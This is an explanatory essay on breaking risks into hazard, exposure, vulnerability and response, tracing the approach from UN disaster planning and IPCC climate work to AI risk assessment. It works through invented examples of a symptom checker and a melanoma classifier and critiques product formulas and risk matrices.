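# Assessing AI risk by its components and interactions

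## What it means to break a risk into components

Risk assessment means working out what harm something might cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers assess the risks of bridges and reactors, governments assess the risks of floods and epidemics, and regulators and researchers have more recently begun to assess the risks of artificial intelligence. In most of this work, risk means the possibility of harm, usually measured by combining its probability with its severity. Researchers who study disasters and climate change also tend to split each risk into the factors that together produce it. These factors are the risk's components (climate researchers also say "determinants"), and the usual list is hazard, exposure, vulnerability and, in some models, response.

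The definition of risk by probability and severity now has legal force in Europe. In the European Union's AI Act, point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the ...". The definition matters because AI applications with higher risk fall under stricter rules, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Risk levels*.

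On this definition, a terrible harm can carry less risk than a moderate one. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of a volcano. A huge eruption may count as a low risk if volcanologists are fairly confident that it is very unlikely, while a moderate eruption that is much more likely would probably count as a higher risk. This is enough to rank the two eruptions, but it gives the mayor of a town on the slope very little idea of what to do about either.

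### A volcano in four parts

The *hazard* here is the eruption and the lava and pyroclastic flows (fast currents of hot gas and rock) it produces. In general, a hazard is a potential source of harm, described by its kind, strength and, where possible, probability. The description matters because one volcano can produce very different dangers. According to the *Report of Expert Group*, published in 1980 by the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO), a glowing avalanche may descend at more than 100 kilometres an hour, while lava generally advances no more than a few tens of metres an hour.

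*Exposure* means the people, assets, institutions or rights that a hazard could reach. In the volcano example, these are the residents, houses, roads and power lines that an eruption would hit.

*Vulnerability* is how susceptible the exposed people or things are to harm once the hazard reaches them. Two houses on the same street are equally exposed to falling ash, but a flat roof is more likely than a sloping one to collapse under the weight. The flat roof is a *driver* of vulnerability. A driver is any specific factor that raises or lowers one component.

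*Response* covers the existing measures that counteract a risk or help people recover, such as shelters, an evacuation plan, and emergency stores of food and water. Some authors call this capacity, or ability to cope.

Each component offers a way to reduce a risk, though some risks have components that can't be changed. Nobody can stop a volcano from erupting, so Zanotti and colleagues treat its hazard as fixed. The hazard from a technology can often be changed. Several countries banned asbestos, for example, which removes the hazard at its source. Authorities can reduce exposure to a volcano by refusing building permits near the crater or closing the area. People can reduce their vulnerability by building sloping roofs, boarding up windows against lava bombs and planting crops that better withstand ash. A town that has no shelters or evacuation plan can also add them.

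These options are separate but far from equally effective. The experts UNDRO convened thought most volcanic phenomena so violent that the vulnerability of people and property in their path is practically 100 per cent. Roofs and shutters help against ash, but the only way to reduce the risk from a glowing avalanche is to have fewer people and goods in its path, either by permanently restricting settlement or by evacuating when an eruption threatens.

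*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a chemical plant that might leak as an example of a risk whose hazard, exposure and vulnerability can all be reduced. The owner can reduce any one of them without changing the other two, by switching to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from any town (exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

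The borders between components are partly a matter of convention, as the treatment of evacuation shows. Zanotti and colleagues list shelters and evacuation plans under vulnerability, and mention capacity only as a fourth component that authors usually include in vulnerability. UNDRO's experts counted evacuation as a reduction in what they called the elements at risk, or exposure. One reason to keep response as a separate component is that an evacuation plan protects people only when officials carry it out, and doing so changes the number of people within reach of the eruption. But separating response creates a danger of double counting, as when an assessor credits a shelter as a response and also rates the residents as less vulnerable because they have it.

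### From disaster planning to AI

The vocabulary took shape at a meeting in Geneva from 9 to 12 July 1979, where UNDRO brought together specialists in earthquakes, storms, floods and volcanoes. Part of their job was to resolve conflicting definitions. UNDRO's earlier studies had used "vulnerability" for the product of natural hazard risk and damage probability, which was roughly what others called risk. At UNESCO, Fournier d'Albe defined risk as the product of seismic hazard, vulnerability and value, where vulnerability was the share of the value that a given earthquake would destroy.

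The meeting settled on terms close to his. It defined natural hazard as the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period, and vulnerability as the degree of loss on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The elements at risk were the population, buildings, public services and economic activities in the area. Risk was the expected number of lives lost and people injured, along with the expected damage and disruption. The experts wanted these terms to help decide where and how to build. In its foreword, UNDRO worried that rapid urbanization was moving ever more people into hazardous areas, which raises losses even if earthquakes and storms stay as frequent as before.

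UNDRO included the scheme in *Mitigating natural disasters* (1991), a UN manual for policy makers. ITC, a Dutch institute for geo-information science, quotes a definition of vulnerability from UNDRO's 1991 work that matches the 1979 one almost word for word. Zanotti and colleagues cite the 1991 manual when they explain what a hazard is, so on this point the AI literature draws directly on UN disaster planning.

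Meanwhile, climate research took up the idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the state of climate science, dates its explicit framing in terms of risk to its special report on extreme events and disasters and the 2014 volume on impacts from its fifth assessment. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), guidance on the term by a group of IPCC authors, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences. It says that the risks of climate impacts result from "dynamic interactions" between hazards, exposure and vulnerability. This definition is looser than UNDRO's because it doesn't require authors to quantify the consequences or their likelihood, although they must give some sense of how uncertain they are.

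The sixth assessment's volume on impacts, summarized in *Summary for Policymakers* (Portner, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), also gave response a larger role. The IPCC describes responses as modulating each of the other three determinants, which fits the evacuation plan fairly well.

The decomposition appeared in AI writing in 2022, in work by Hendrycks and Mazeika on existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They complained that the literature on such risks lacked a grounded discussion of risk, and they borrowed industrial safety's notional equation, in which hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. In 2023 and 2024, Novelli and colleagues published a framework designed for direct use with the AI Act. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati published a more philosophical treatment in 2024.

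### An analysis, not a rival definition

Zanotti and colleagues do not see the AI Act and disaster researchers as disagreeing about what risk is. They argue that someone can define risk by probability and severity and still break a particular risk into components, as an extra step in the analysis, to find places to intervene. They therefore criticize the AI Act's definition as insufficient for assessing and reducing AI risks, but do not call it false.

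They also make the stronger claim that there is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present. An eruption on an empty island puts no one at risk, and neither does a hazard that reaches only people it cannot hurt. One of their reviewers raised the case of a population in which some people have become practically invulnerable while the rest have not. They answer that the hazard remains but the overall risk falls, because fewer of the exposed people are vulnerable. So the claim holds for each person or thing individually, while the risk to a population falls gradually.

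Reisinger and colleagues apply the three-part model to the impacts of climate change but say that it does not generally apply to risks from *responses* to climate change, such as a policy that fails or an investment that causes trouble elsewhere, because a climatic event may play no direct part in them. This limit depends partly on how "hazard" is defined. In the IPCC's usage a hazard is climatic, whereas Zanotti and colleagues accept any source of potential harm, including a technology, so a badly designed policy could itself be a hazard. Their definition works for a policy with harmful side effects, but less well for one that simply achieves nothing, since a failure to deliver a benefit is hard to describe as a source of harm with people in its reach. The rule that all three components must be present is probably best understood as a rule about harms that have an identifiable source.

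### What a probability and a severity leave out

Two hypothetical towns each face a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of a volcanic eruption that would kill 50 people. The two risks have the same probability and severity. But in the first town, 10,000 people live within reach of the eruption, and good buildings would protect all but 0.5 per cent of them. In the second, only 100 people live within reach, in houses so flimsy that half of them would die. The second town could plausibly end its risk by moving those 100 people. The first would have to move 10,000 people, most of whom are already fairly safe, so it would do better to identify its unsafe buildings.

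According to the disaster medicine guidelines in *Health Disaster Management* (2002), working through the elements of a disaster should help explain why similar events turn into a disaster in one setting and not in another. A severity figure records that difference without explaining it.

Breaking a risk into components also lets us see how it will change. The eruption's probability may stay flat for a century while the town doubles in size. Reisinger and colleagues say that an author who looks only at how often and how badly rivers will flood, and assumes that society stays the same, should state that assumption, because social and economic change could alter the direction of the trend in risk as well as its size. They also tell authors not to write "flood risk" when referring only to the frequency and intensity of floods.

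Breaking a risk into components also shows which parts are poorly understood. UNDRO's experts found the techniques for assessing natural hazards "reasonably adequate", while information on vulnerability was scarcer, less reliable and less clearly defined. An assessor who reports only a single severity figure hides how much weaker the vulnerability estimate is.

People can also overlook a large exposure when the hazard is low. The Bundesnetzagentur says that personalised product suggestions present no particular risk. Zanotti and colleagues agree that such recommender systems look harmless compared with a system whose errors can kill, but they consider the risks significant because the systems reach virtually every user of very popular platforms. Neither judgement is obviously wrong. They differ on how much weight to give many small harms, a disagreement that is hard to state without a separate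 word for exposure.

### Two neighbouring tools

People often confuse a decomposition with a taxonomy, which sorts risks into kinds. Hendrycks and Mazeika provide both in one paper. Besides their equation, they sort AI risks by scope (an individual AI system, the organization that runs it, or institutions and society at large) and list speculative hazards such as weaponization and deception. Each hazard on that list can exist without the others, so removing weaponization would still leave deception. A risk's components, however, are all needed to produce it, so if Zanotti and colleagues are right, removing exposure would leave no risk. A taxonomy is useful for checking that nobody has forgotten a kind of risk, but classifying a risk does not explain what produces it.

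The other neighbour comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

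They prefer this to the common formula of probability times consequence because multiplying throws information away. An eruption with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people and one with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing 100 both average ten deaths a year, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk.

Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets is compatible with the components: the list records how much is at stake in each scenario, and the components help explain why. For the volcano, the scenarios might be light ash, heavy ash and a glowing avalanche down the south slope. Their probabilities come from the hazard. Their consequences depend on how strong the hazard is, who lives there, how they have built and whether the evacuation works. If the town moves, the consequences shrink in every scenario, but the probabilities don't change.

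Critics of a large study of reactor safety objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding to their list a catch-all category for everything nobody had thought of, with its own probability. Thinking in components helps somewhat with unlisted accidents, because a person who lives far from the reactor is safer from many of them.

The word "hazard" has different meanings in these literatures. UNDRO defined it in 1979 as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick leave probability out. For them, the ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth. They add that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, which seems to contradict Zanotti and colleagues. The difference is mostly between principle and practice. In principle, there is no risk when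 nobody is within reach of a hazard, but in practice somebody nearly always is.

All of this concerns one risk at a time. A *multi-hazard* assessment covers several hazards and how one triggers or changes another, as when an earthquake sets off a landslide. A *multi-risk* assessment covers several risks and how their exposures, vulnerabilities and consequences interact.

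## How the components combine into an estimate

Naming a risk's components doesn't tell anyone how large the risk is. For that, an assessor needs a rule for combining them. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a product:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

They call this equation "notional". "Hazard" stands for the hazard's severity and prevalence, and "×" only indicates that the components interact, so the equation isn't meant for multiplying numerical scores for hazard, exposure and vulnerability to get a risk score. Multiplication is still a sensible choice of notation because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, which matches the claim of Zanotti and colleagues that a risk needs all three components.

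The equation is mainly useful for sorting interventions by the component they reduce, and Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research this way. In their scheme, robustness work reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment makes hazards from the model itself rarer and less severe.

They also give a longer version, which takes response into account:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

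They write that the ability to cope may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. Because existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, they take the equation to show that the risk of such events is "limitlessly great". The equation can't support this conclusion, because its signs only mean that the components interact. A town with no shelters, ambulances or evacuation plan may have no ability to cope with an eruption, but the eruption can't kill more people than are there. There may be good reasons to treat a permanent catastrophe as worse than any finite loss, but dividing by zero doesn't justify doing so.

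### From the equation to a number of people

To get a number, an assessor has to replace each component with something that people can count or estimate. The usual form is a sum over hazard events, numbered $i$, and exposed groups, numbered $g$:

$$\text{Expected number harmed} = \sum_i \sum_g p_i \, N_{ig} \, v_{ig}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that event $i$ happens in a given period, $N_{ig}$ is the number of people in group $g$ within its reach, and $v_{ig}$ is the share of those people it would harm. For the two hypothetical towns near a volcano, each with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an eruption, the estimates are 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.005 and 0.01 × 100 × 0.5, which both equal half a death a year.

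The sum requires a probability for every event, which assessors of new technologies often lack. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how likely several events are to happen in the same year (their joint probability).

An invented AI example shows the arithmetic. A symptom checker is a program that asks people about their complaints and advises them whether to see a doctor. Suppose one handles 5,000 urgent cases a year and wrongly reassures 2 per cent of them, and that 30 per cent of the wrongly reassured patients come to harm because they seek help too late. Then

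$$5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 30$$

people come to harm each year. In this case the 2 per cent applies to each patient separately, whereas an eruption hits a whole town at once. If the program's errors are independent of each other, the yearly toll will stay fairly close to 30. The towns would have no deaths in most years and 50 in a bad one.

Halving any factor halves the result. The toll would fall from 30 to 15 if the program made half as many errors, if half of the urgent cases went straight to a nurse, or if follow-up calls halved the share of wrongly reassured patients who come to harm. The operator can therefore ask which of these changes is cheapest. The follow-up calls are a response, and they enter the calculation as another factor, here 0.5. Without them that factor is 1 and the toll is 30, so having no response doesn't make the result infinite.

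The uncertainties multiply too. If each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true toll could be anywhere from about 4 to 240.

### Vulnerability curves

Using a single number for the share harmed is a simplification, because harm usually depends on how strong the hazard is. A *vulnerability curve* gives the damage for each strength of the hazard, which might be measured by how violently the ground shakes in an earthquake or how deep the water is in a flood.

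The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) sets out the steps for estimating flood risk. Analysts first use past records to estimate how often the river carries a given volume of water per second. They then work out how high the water would stand at that volume, and use a curve to estimate the levee's chance of failure, which rises with the height of the water. To estimate the losses if it fails, they use depth-damage curves, which are based on earlier floods and show how property damage rises with the depth of the water.

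The shape of these curves matters because damage rarely rises in proportion to strength. Suppose a house loses 10 per cent of its value in one metre of water and 60 per cent in two metres, and a flood is equally likely to bring two metres of water or none. The expected loss is 30 per cent, halfway between zero and 60. An analyst who looked up the average depth of one metre on the curve would get only 10 per cent. So analysts have to find the damage at each strength before taking the average.

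Curves can also be wrong. During Hurricane Katrina, some of New Orleans' levees collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand, because the soil under them was weaker than their designers had thought. Data on deaths are especially scarce. According to the National Research Council, only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 had killed 10 or more people, so models that predict flood deaths are hard to check. Even in mature risk assessments, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not uncommon.

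For the symptom checker, the hazard's strength could be how many hours a wrong reassurance delays treatment. Some patients would recover fully after a six-hour delay but not after a three-day one. The 30 per cent figure would then be an average over short and long delays, so it would change if patients started to return sooner, even if the program made just as many mistakes.

### Why multiplying averages can fail

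The same 5,000 cases might come from two quite different groups.

| Group | Urgent cases | Wrongly reassured | Share of those harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 4,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 6% | 70% | 42 |
| All cases, using averages | 5,000 | 2% | 30% | 30 |
| All cases, adding the groups | 5,000 | | | 50 |

The averages across all 5,000 cases are still 2 per cent and 30 per cent. But the total is 50 people, 20 more than the earlier calculation gave.

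It missed them because the program fails most often with the patients its failures hurt most. Of the 100 wrongly reassured patients, 60 come from the smaller group, but multiplying the averages assumes that the 100 are a typical cross-section of all 5,000. The smaller group may consist of old people with several illnesses, whose symptoms are harder to interpret and for whom delay is more dangerous.

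In general, if $e$ is the error rate and $v$ the share harmed, the average of their product is

$$\overline{e\,v} = \bar{e}\,\bar{v} + \operatorname{Cov}(e, v)$$

where the covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(e, v)$ measures how far the two rise and fall together across cases. In the example, the first term is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 and the covariance is 0.004. Multiplied by 5,000 cases, they give the 30 people whom the simple calculation finds and the 20 whom it misses.

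A correlation can also make the simple calculation overestimate the harm. If 35 per cent of the wrongly reassured were harmed in the larger group and only 10 per cent in the smaller one, the averages would again be 2 and 30 per cent, but the total would be 14 + 6 = 20.

An operator can get the right answer by calculating each group separately and adding the results, or by using a conditional figure, the share harmed among the patients whom the program wrongly reassured. That share is 50 per cent, and 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 50. The operator can measure it by following up those patients, but using an estimate of how susceptible its users are in general will give the wrong number.

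Splitting the users also changes what the operator should do first. Halving the error rate in the smaller group would spare 21 people a year, while halving it in the larger group would spare 4.

The problem has caused the most trouble in the analysis of terrorism, where US agencies used a similar product, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is roughly the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence includes how many people it would reach. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors. Brown and Cox (2011) emphasize in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that such correlations can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a second symptom checker also has 5,000 urgent cases and a 2 per cent error rate, but harms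 40 per cent of the wrongly reassured in every group, or 40 people. Someone who multiplies averages would rank it as worse than the first program, because that method gives only 30 for the first program, but the second is better because the first actually harms 50.

The National Research Council was more moderate. Its committee thought threat, vulnerability and consequence were a suitable way to break down a risk, but not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. In principle, it said, analysts can account for how the factors depend on each other by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those. But that doesn't account for feedback, where a choice about one factor changes another. For instance, better flood protection can encourage people to build on the flood plain, which puts more property at risk when a flood does come. Feedback could affect the symptom checker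 too. If its makers halved the error rate and its better reputation doubled the number of urgent cases, it would wrongly reassure as many people as before.

Intelligent attackers create the most difficult feedback because they respond to the defence. Brown and Cox point out that an estimate of where an attack is likely can become wrong if the attackers learn of it and strike elsewhere. Cox instead proposes a model in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses a defence accordingly. Similarly, a fixed probability of deliberate AI misuse makes little sense if the people misusing it change their methods whenever a developer adds a safeguard.

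Ezell, a defender of the product formula, complained that critics relied on toy examples. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in use. The National Research Council judged the department's models to be near the state of the art for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which involve no adversary planning a response, and noted that analysts had validated them against real events. Others have tried to repair the product formula. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, derive a general formula that resembles it but gives each parameter a clear meaning.

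### Indices for comparing countries and companies

Not every formula is meant to produce a number of people. The WorldRiskIndex, part of Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *WorldRiskReport 2026* (2026), ranks 193 countries by their risk of disaster from natural events and climate change. An alliance of aid organizations publishes the report together with an institute for international law at Ruhr University Bochum, which has calculated the index since 2018. The index is the geometric mean of exposure and vulnerability:

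$$\text{WorldRiskIndex} = \sqrt{\text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}$$

The exposure figure already covers how strongly earthquakes, cyclones, floods and other events affect the population, so hazard is not a separate factor. Response is part of vulnerability, which combines a society's susceptibility with its capacities to cope in the short term and adapt in the long term.

A geometric mean prevents a high value for one component from making up for a very low value for the other. A country with an exposure of 1 and a vulnerability of 81 would score 41 on an ordinary average, ahead of a country with 40 on both. With the geometric mean it scores 9 and the other country 40, which fits the idea that a very fragile society is in little danger from hazards that hardly ever reach it. Multiplying the two figures would rank countries in the same order. But the geometric mean is harder to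 interpret, because halving a country's exposure lowers its score by only about 29 per cent.

The index separates countries that a map of storms alone would group together. The German edition, Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *WeltRisikoBericht 2026* (2026), notes that Japan and the United States are about as exposed to storms as many countries of the Global South, but face only a fraction of the risk because they have early warning, building standards and stable institutions.

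Deutschlandfunk's *Weltrisikobericht* (2026) reports that the Philippines, India and Indonesia lead the 2026 ranking and that Germany is 99th. In 2021 the index placed Germany 161st of 181 countries. Some of that jump may reflect real changes, but the publishers completely revised the model in 2022, and it now uses 100 indicators, so the difference between the two ranks is weak evidence that Germany's risk changed.

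A national index also has the symptom checker's problem. It multiplies one exposure figure by one vulnerability figure for a whole country, although the poorest households may live on the land that floods first. In the World Bank paper *One-Fifth of the World's Population Is at High Risk of Climate-Related Hazards*, Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues avoid this by combining data on household vulnerability with local exposure to droughts, floods, heatwaves and cyclones. They expect 4.5 billion people to experience such events but count only about a fifth of the world's population as at high risk.

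Composite scores are also used in AI, though mostly to measure something other than risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. They measure what the companies have committed to do, so a score of 34 per cent does not mean a company is four times as safe as one that scored 8.

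People choose the weight given to each component, and they change weights for practical reasons. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant programmes. It did this to make its priorities depend less on assumptions about what terrorists might do, not because anyone had found that the threat had halved.

### Adding up the parts of an AI system

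Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model for monitoring an AI system while people are using it. They start from expected harm, in which the harm of each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. They then divide the total among three parts of the system:

$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}$$

The letters stand for datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms. Banerjee and Raju also call these components, but they are parts of a machine, and all three are sources of hazard. Exposure and vulnerability enter the estimate only through the harm that an assessor assigns to each outcome. This explains why Banerjee and Raju add their components, while Hendrycks and Mazeika multiply theirs. A risk disappears if nobody is exposed to it, but a system with flawless training data can still do harm because of its model.

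Banerjee and Raju add up the risks of the parts, which lets them give each part a risk budget. A monitor cannot observe the true risks, so it estimates them from the system's inputs and behavior. If one part appears to exceed its budget, the monitor can restrict a dataset, cut the available computing power or switch to a safer model. Banerjee and Raju prove that the risks stay within budget with a chosen probability if the monitor's estimates are well calibrated and suitable interventions exist. Operators would have to establish both conditions for each system.

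Dividing the harm among components is difficult because the parts of an AI system interact. Suppose that better training data alone would cut the number of people harmed by the symptom checker from 50 to 15, and that a better model alone would cut it from 50 to 20. The first improvement prevents 35 cases and the second prevents 30. These add up to 65, more than the original 50, because some of the harm arises only when poor data and a poor model are combined. There is no single correct way to divide that harm between them.

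Banerjee and Raju describe the sum as an operational device for diagnosis and budgeting. They do not claim that the three parts are causally independent, and they use the calibration procedure to allocate the effects of interactions. They also leave out human oversight, external tools and the setting in which people use the system, and call the result a deliberately restricted first approximation. A high figure for datasets therefore does not prove that the data caused the harm.

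### Arithmetic on scores

Many organizations have no probabilities or head counts to multiply, so they use ratings instead. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in engineering, a team lists the ways a product could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means the failure is very hard to notice in time. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000, and addresses the failure with the highest score first.

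The difficulty is that such ratings are *ordinal*. They put things in order without saying how far apart they are, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them can produce an order that depends on how the team happened to number its scale. Take two failures:

- Failure A has severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 4, which gives 80.
- Failure B has severity 5, occurrence 5 and detection 4, which gives 100.

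B comes first. If the team reverses its scales, so that 1 is the worst rating and the lowest product is the most urgent, A becomes 1 × 9 × 7 = 63 and B becomes 6 × 6 × 7 = 252. A now comes first, although the team has learned nothing new about either failure. The Society of Petroleum Engineers describes a review of 30 papers on risk matrices that found the same arbitrariness, since some users give higher risks higher scores and others give them lower scores.

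A risk matrix is a table with frequency ratings along one side and severity ratings along the other. Each cell assigns a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) examined the mathematical properties of these matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two users may also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because the categories leave room for interpretation.

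Cox's most surprising result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, a matrix with four cells might rate a risk as low if its probability and its loss are both below half of the maximum, and as medium if only one of them is. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is then low, and one with a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.05 is medium. But the expected loss of the first is 0.14, four times the 0.035 of the second. Among all risks whose probability and loss add up to 0.75, every risk that this matrix rates as low has a larger expected loss than every risk that it rates as medium. Tossing a coin would rank these risks better. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, makes the same point about negative correlations in general.

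Defenders of scoring mostly accept the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, lists Cox's objections and agrees that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He values them because they produce timely results in a workshop and present data concisely. These are fair reasons to organize a discussion with a matrix, but they don't justify spending money in the order of its scores. Even correct scores don't show how much each measure costs or how much risk it would remove.

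*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, that tested how well matrices communicate risk. Matrices were not always better than plain text. Participants understood them better when the labels showed that the steps on the scale grew geometrically, as from 1 to 10 to 100.

In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposes using a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, such as ten. This helps distinguish hazards that differ enormously in size. If the occurrence ratings of failures A and B followed a tenfold scale, B would happen 1,000 times as often as A, but multiplying the ratings would treat it as only two and a half times as frequent. Adding the ratings avoids this error, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the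 underlying quantities.

Using a logarithmic scale removes much of Cox's objection, though not the problems of correlated factors and coarse categories. Scoring also loses some of the convenience that made it attractive, because a team has to estimate how often a failure happens and how much harm it does, at least to the nearest power of ten.

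## Hazards in AI systems

Hazards are often harder to identify in AI systems than in the volcano example. Suppose a program that examines photographs of moles tells a patient that her melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is harmless. The hazard could be the program itself, its limited ability to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, the particular fault that caused the mistake, or the mistaken answer. The choice affects whom an assessor counts as exposed and which remedies the assessor considers.

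### Rival definitions

The broad definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm is also standard in product safety, where it appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), which proposes a framework for managing the root causes of AI risks, starts from this definition and notes that individual industries adapt it. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262, for example, covers only harm caused by a part that doesn't work as designed. This narrower definition suits cars, where the risk usually comes from a faulty subsystem, but it suits AI less well because an AI system can do harm while working as its makers intended.

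*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), separates incidents, in which AI leads to actual harm, from hazards, which are potential dangers. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities and the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

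The OECD wanted definitions for a common reporting system, and events are easier to report than sources of harm because they have a date and a place. But as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, defines incidents differently from the OECD. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it counts near harms as incidents, including a case of Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. The OECD would presumably classify that case as a hazard if nobody was hurt. The database has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Its editors plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards, but until they do, the two organizations' incident counts are not comparable.

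*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) objects that the OECD's test is hard to apply right after an event. Staff at an AI company may not know whether the event "could plausibly" endanger the water supply, for example, especially if no expert on water infrastructure is on call. The paper proposes a more mechanical rule so that a company can decide quickly whether to notify the government. Such a rule will probably miss some events that its writers didn't foresee.

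People in security work more often speak of threats, which are hazards with intent behind them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that someone intends harm, which isn't true of every AI risk. A clinic would be a threat if it altered photographs to make the mole program report cancers so that it could bill for operations. A badly lit photograph can also fool the program, but it doesn't adapt to the developer's defences as an attacker does.

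### One classifier, three hazards

Zanotti and colleagues use a skin cancer detector as an example of a high-hazard system, noting that it may be more accurate than a doctor but a misdiagnosis can still be fatal. Much depends on what an assessor calls the hazard, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the program examines 10,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have melanoma. It misses 10 of the melanomas (5 per cent), and half of those 10 patients are harmed because treatment starts too late.

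| What the assessor calls the hazard | People exposed | Share of them harmed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 10,000 patients it examines | 0.05% | 5 |
| Its tendency to miss melanomas | 200 patients with melanoma | 2.5% | 5 |
| A missed melanoma | 10 patients with a missed melanoma | 50% | 5 |

The total number of injured patients is the same in every row, but the share harmed, which is the usual measure of vulnerability, varies by a factor of 1,000. Each row's exposure and vulnerability figures are correct only when used together. An assessor who combined the exposure from the top row with the vulnerability from the bottom row would predict 5,000 injured patients.

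The totals also match only because the table covers one kind of harm. If the program wrongly reports cancer in 5 per cent of the 9,800 healthy patients, 490 people may have a needless biopsy. An assessor who regards the program as the hazard has a reason to look for these cases, which an assessor who starts from missed melanomas would not count.

The choice of hazard also suggests different remedies. If the program is the hazard, the obvious remedy is to withdraw it, as several countries did with asbestos. But if doctors working without it would miss 16 of the 200 melanomas, withdrawing it would raise the number of patients harmed by late treatment from 5 to 8. If the hazard is the tendency to miss melanomas, the developer can look for its drivers, such as training photographs that show mostly pale skin. If the hazard is the missed melanoma, the clinic can ask a doctor to check the results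 or re-examine patients after three months.

Standards and reporting systems also define hazards differently. If the manufacturer promised that the program would detect 95 per cent of melanomas, the program meets its specification even when it misses the other 5 per cent. Under a definition limited to malfunctions, the ten misses might therefore not involve a hazard. Under the OECD's definition, the five misses that injure patients are incidents and the other five are hazards. A known flaw in a program that no clinic has used yet could also count as a hazard, since the OECD includes circumstances as well as events.

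A hazard can also come from something a system does well. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The missed melanoma is an example of the first, and a program that writes convincing fraudulent letters is an example of the second, which gets worse as the program becomes more capable. The two can combine when a system is good at planning but bad at foreseeing side effects, and so carries out an unsafe plan efficiently.

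Defining a hazard as a source of harm is more useful when assessing risk before anyone has been harmed, provided that the assessor specifies the source and keeps to it throughout. A register of past incidents works better if it defines hazards as events.

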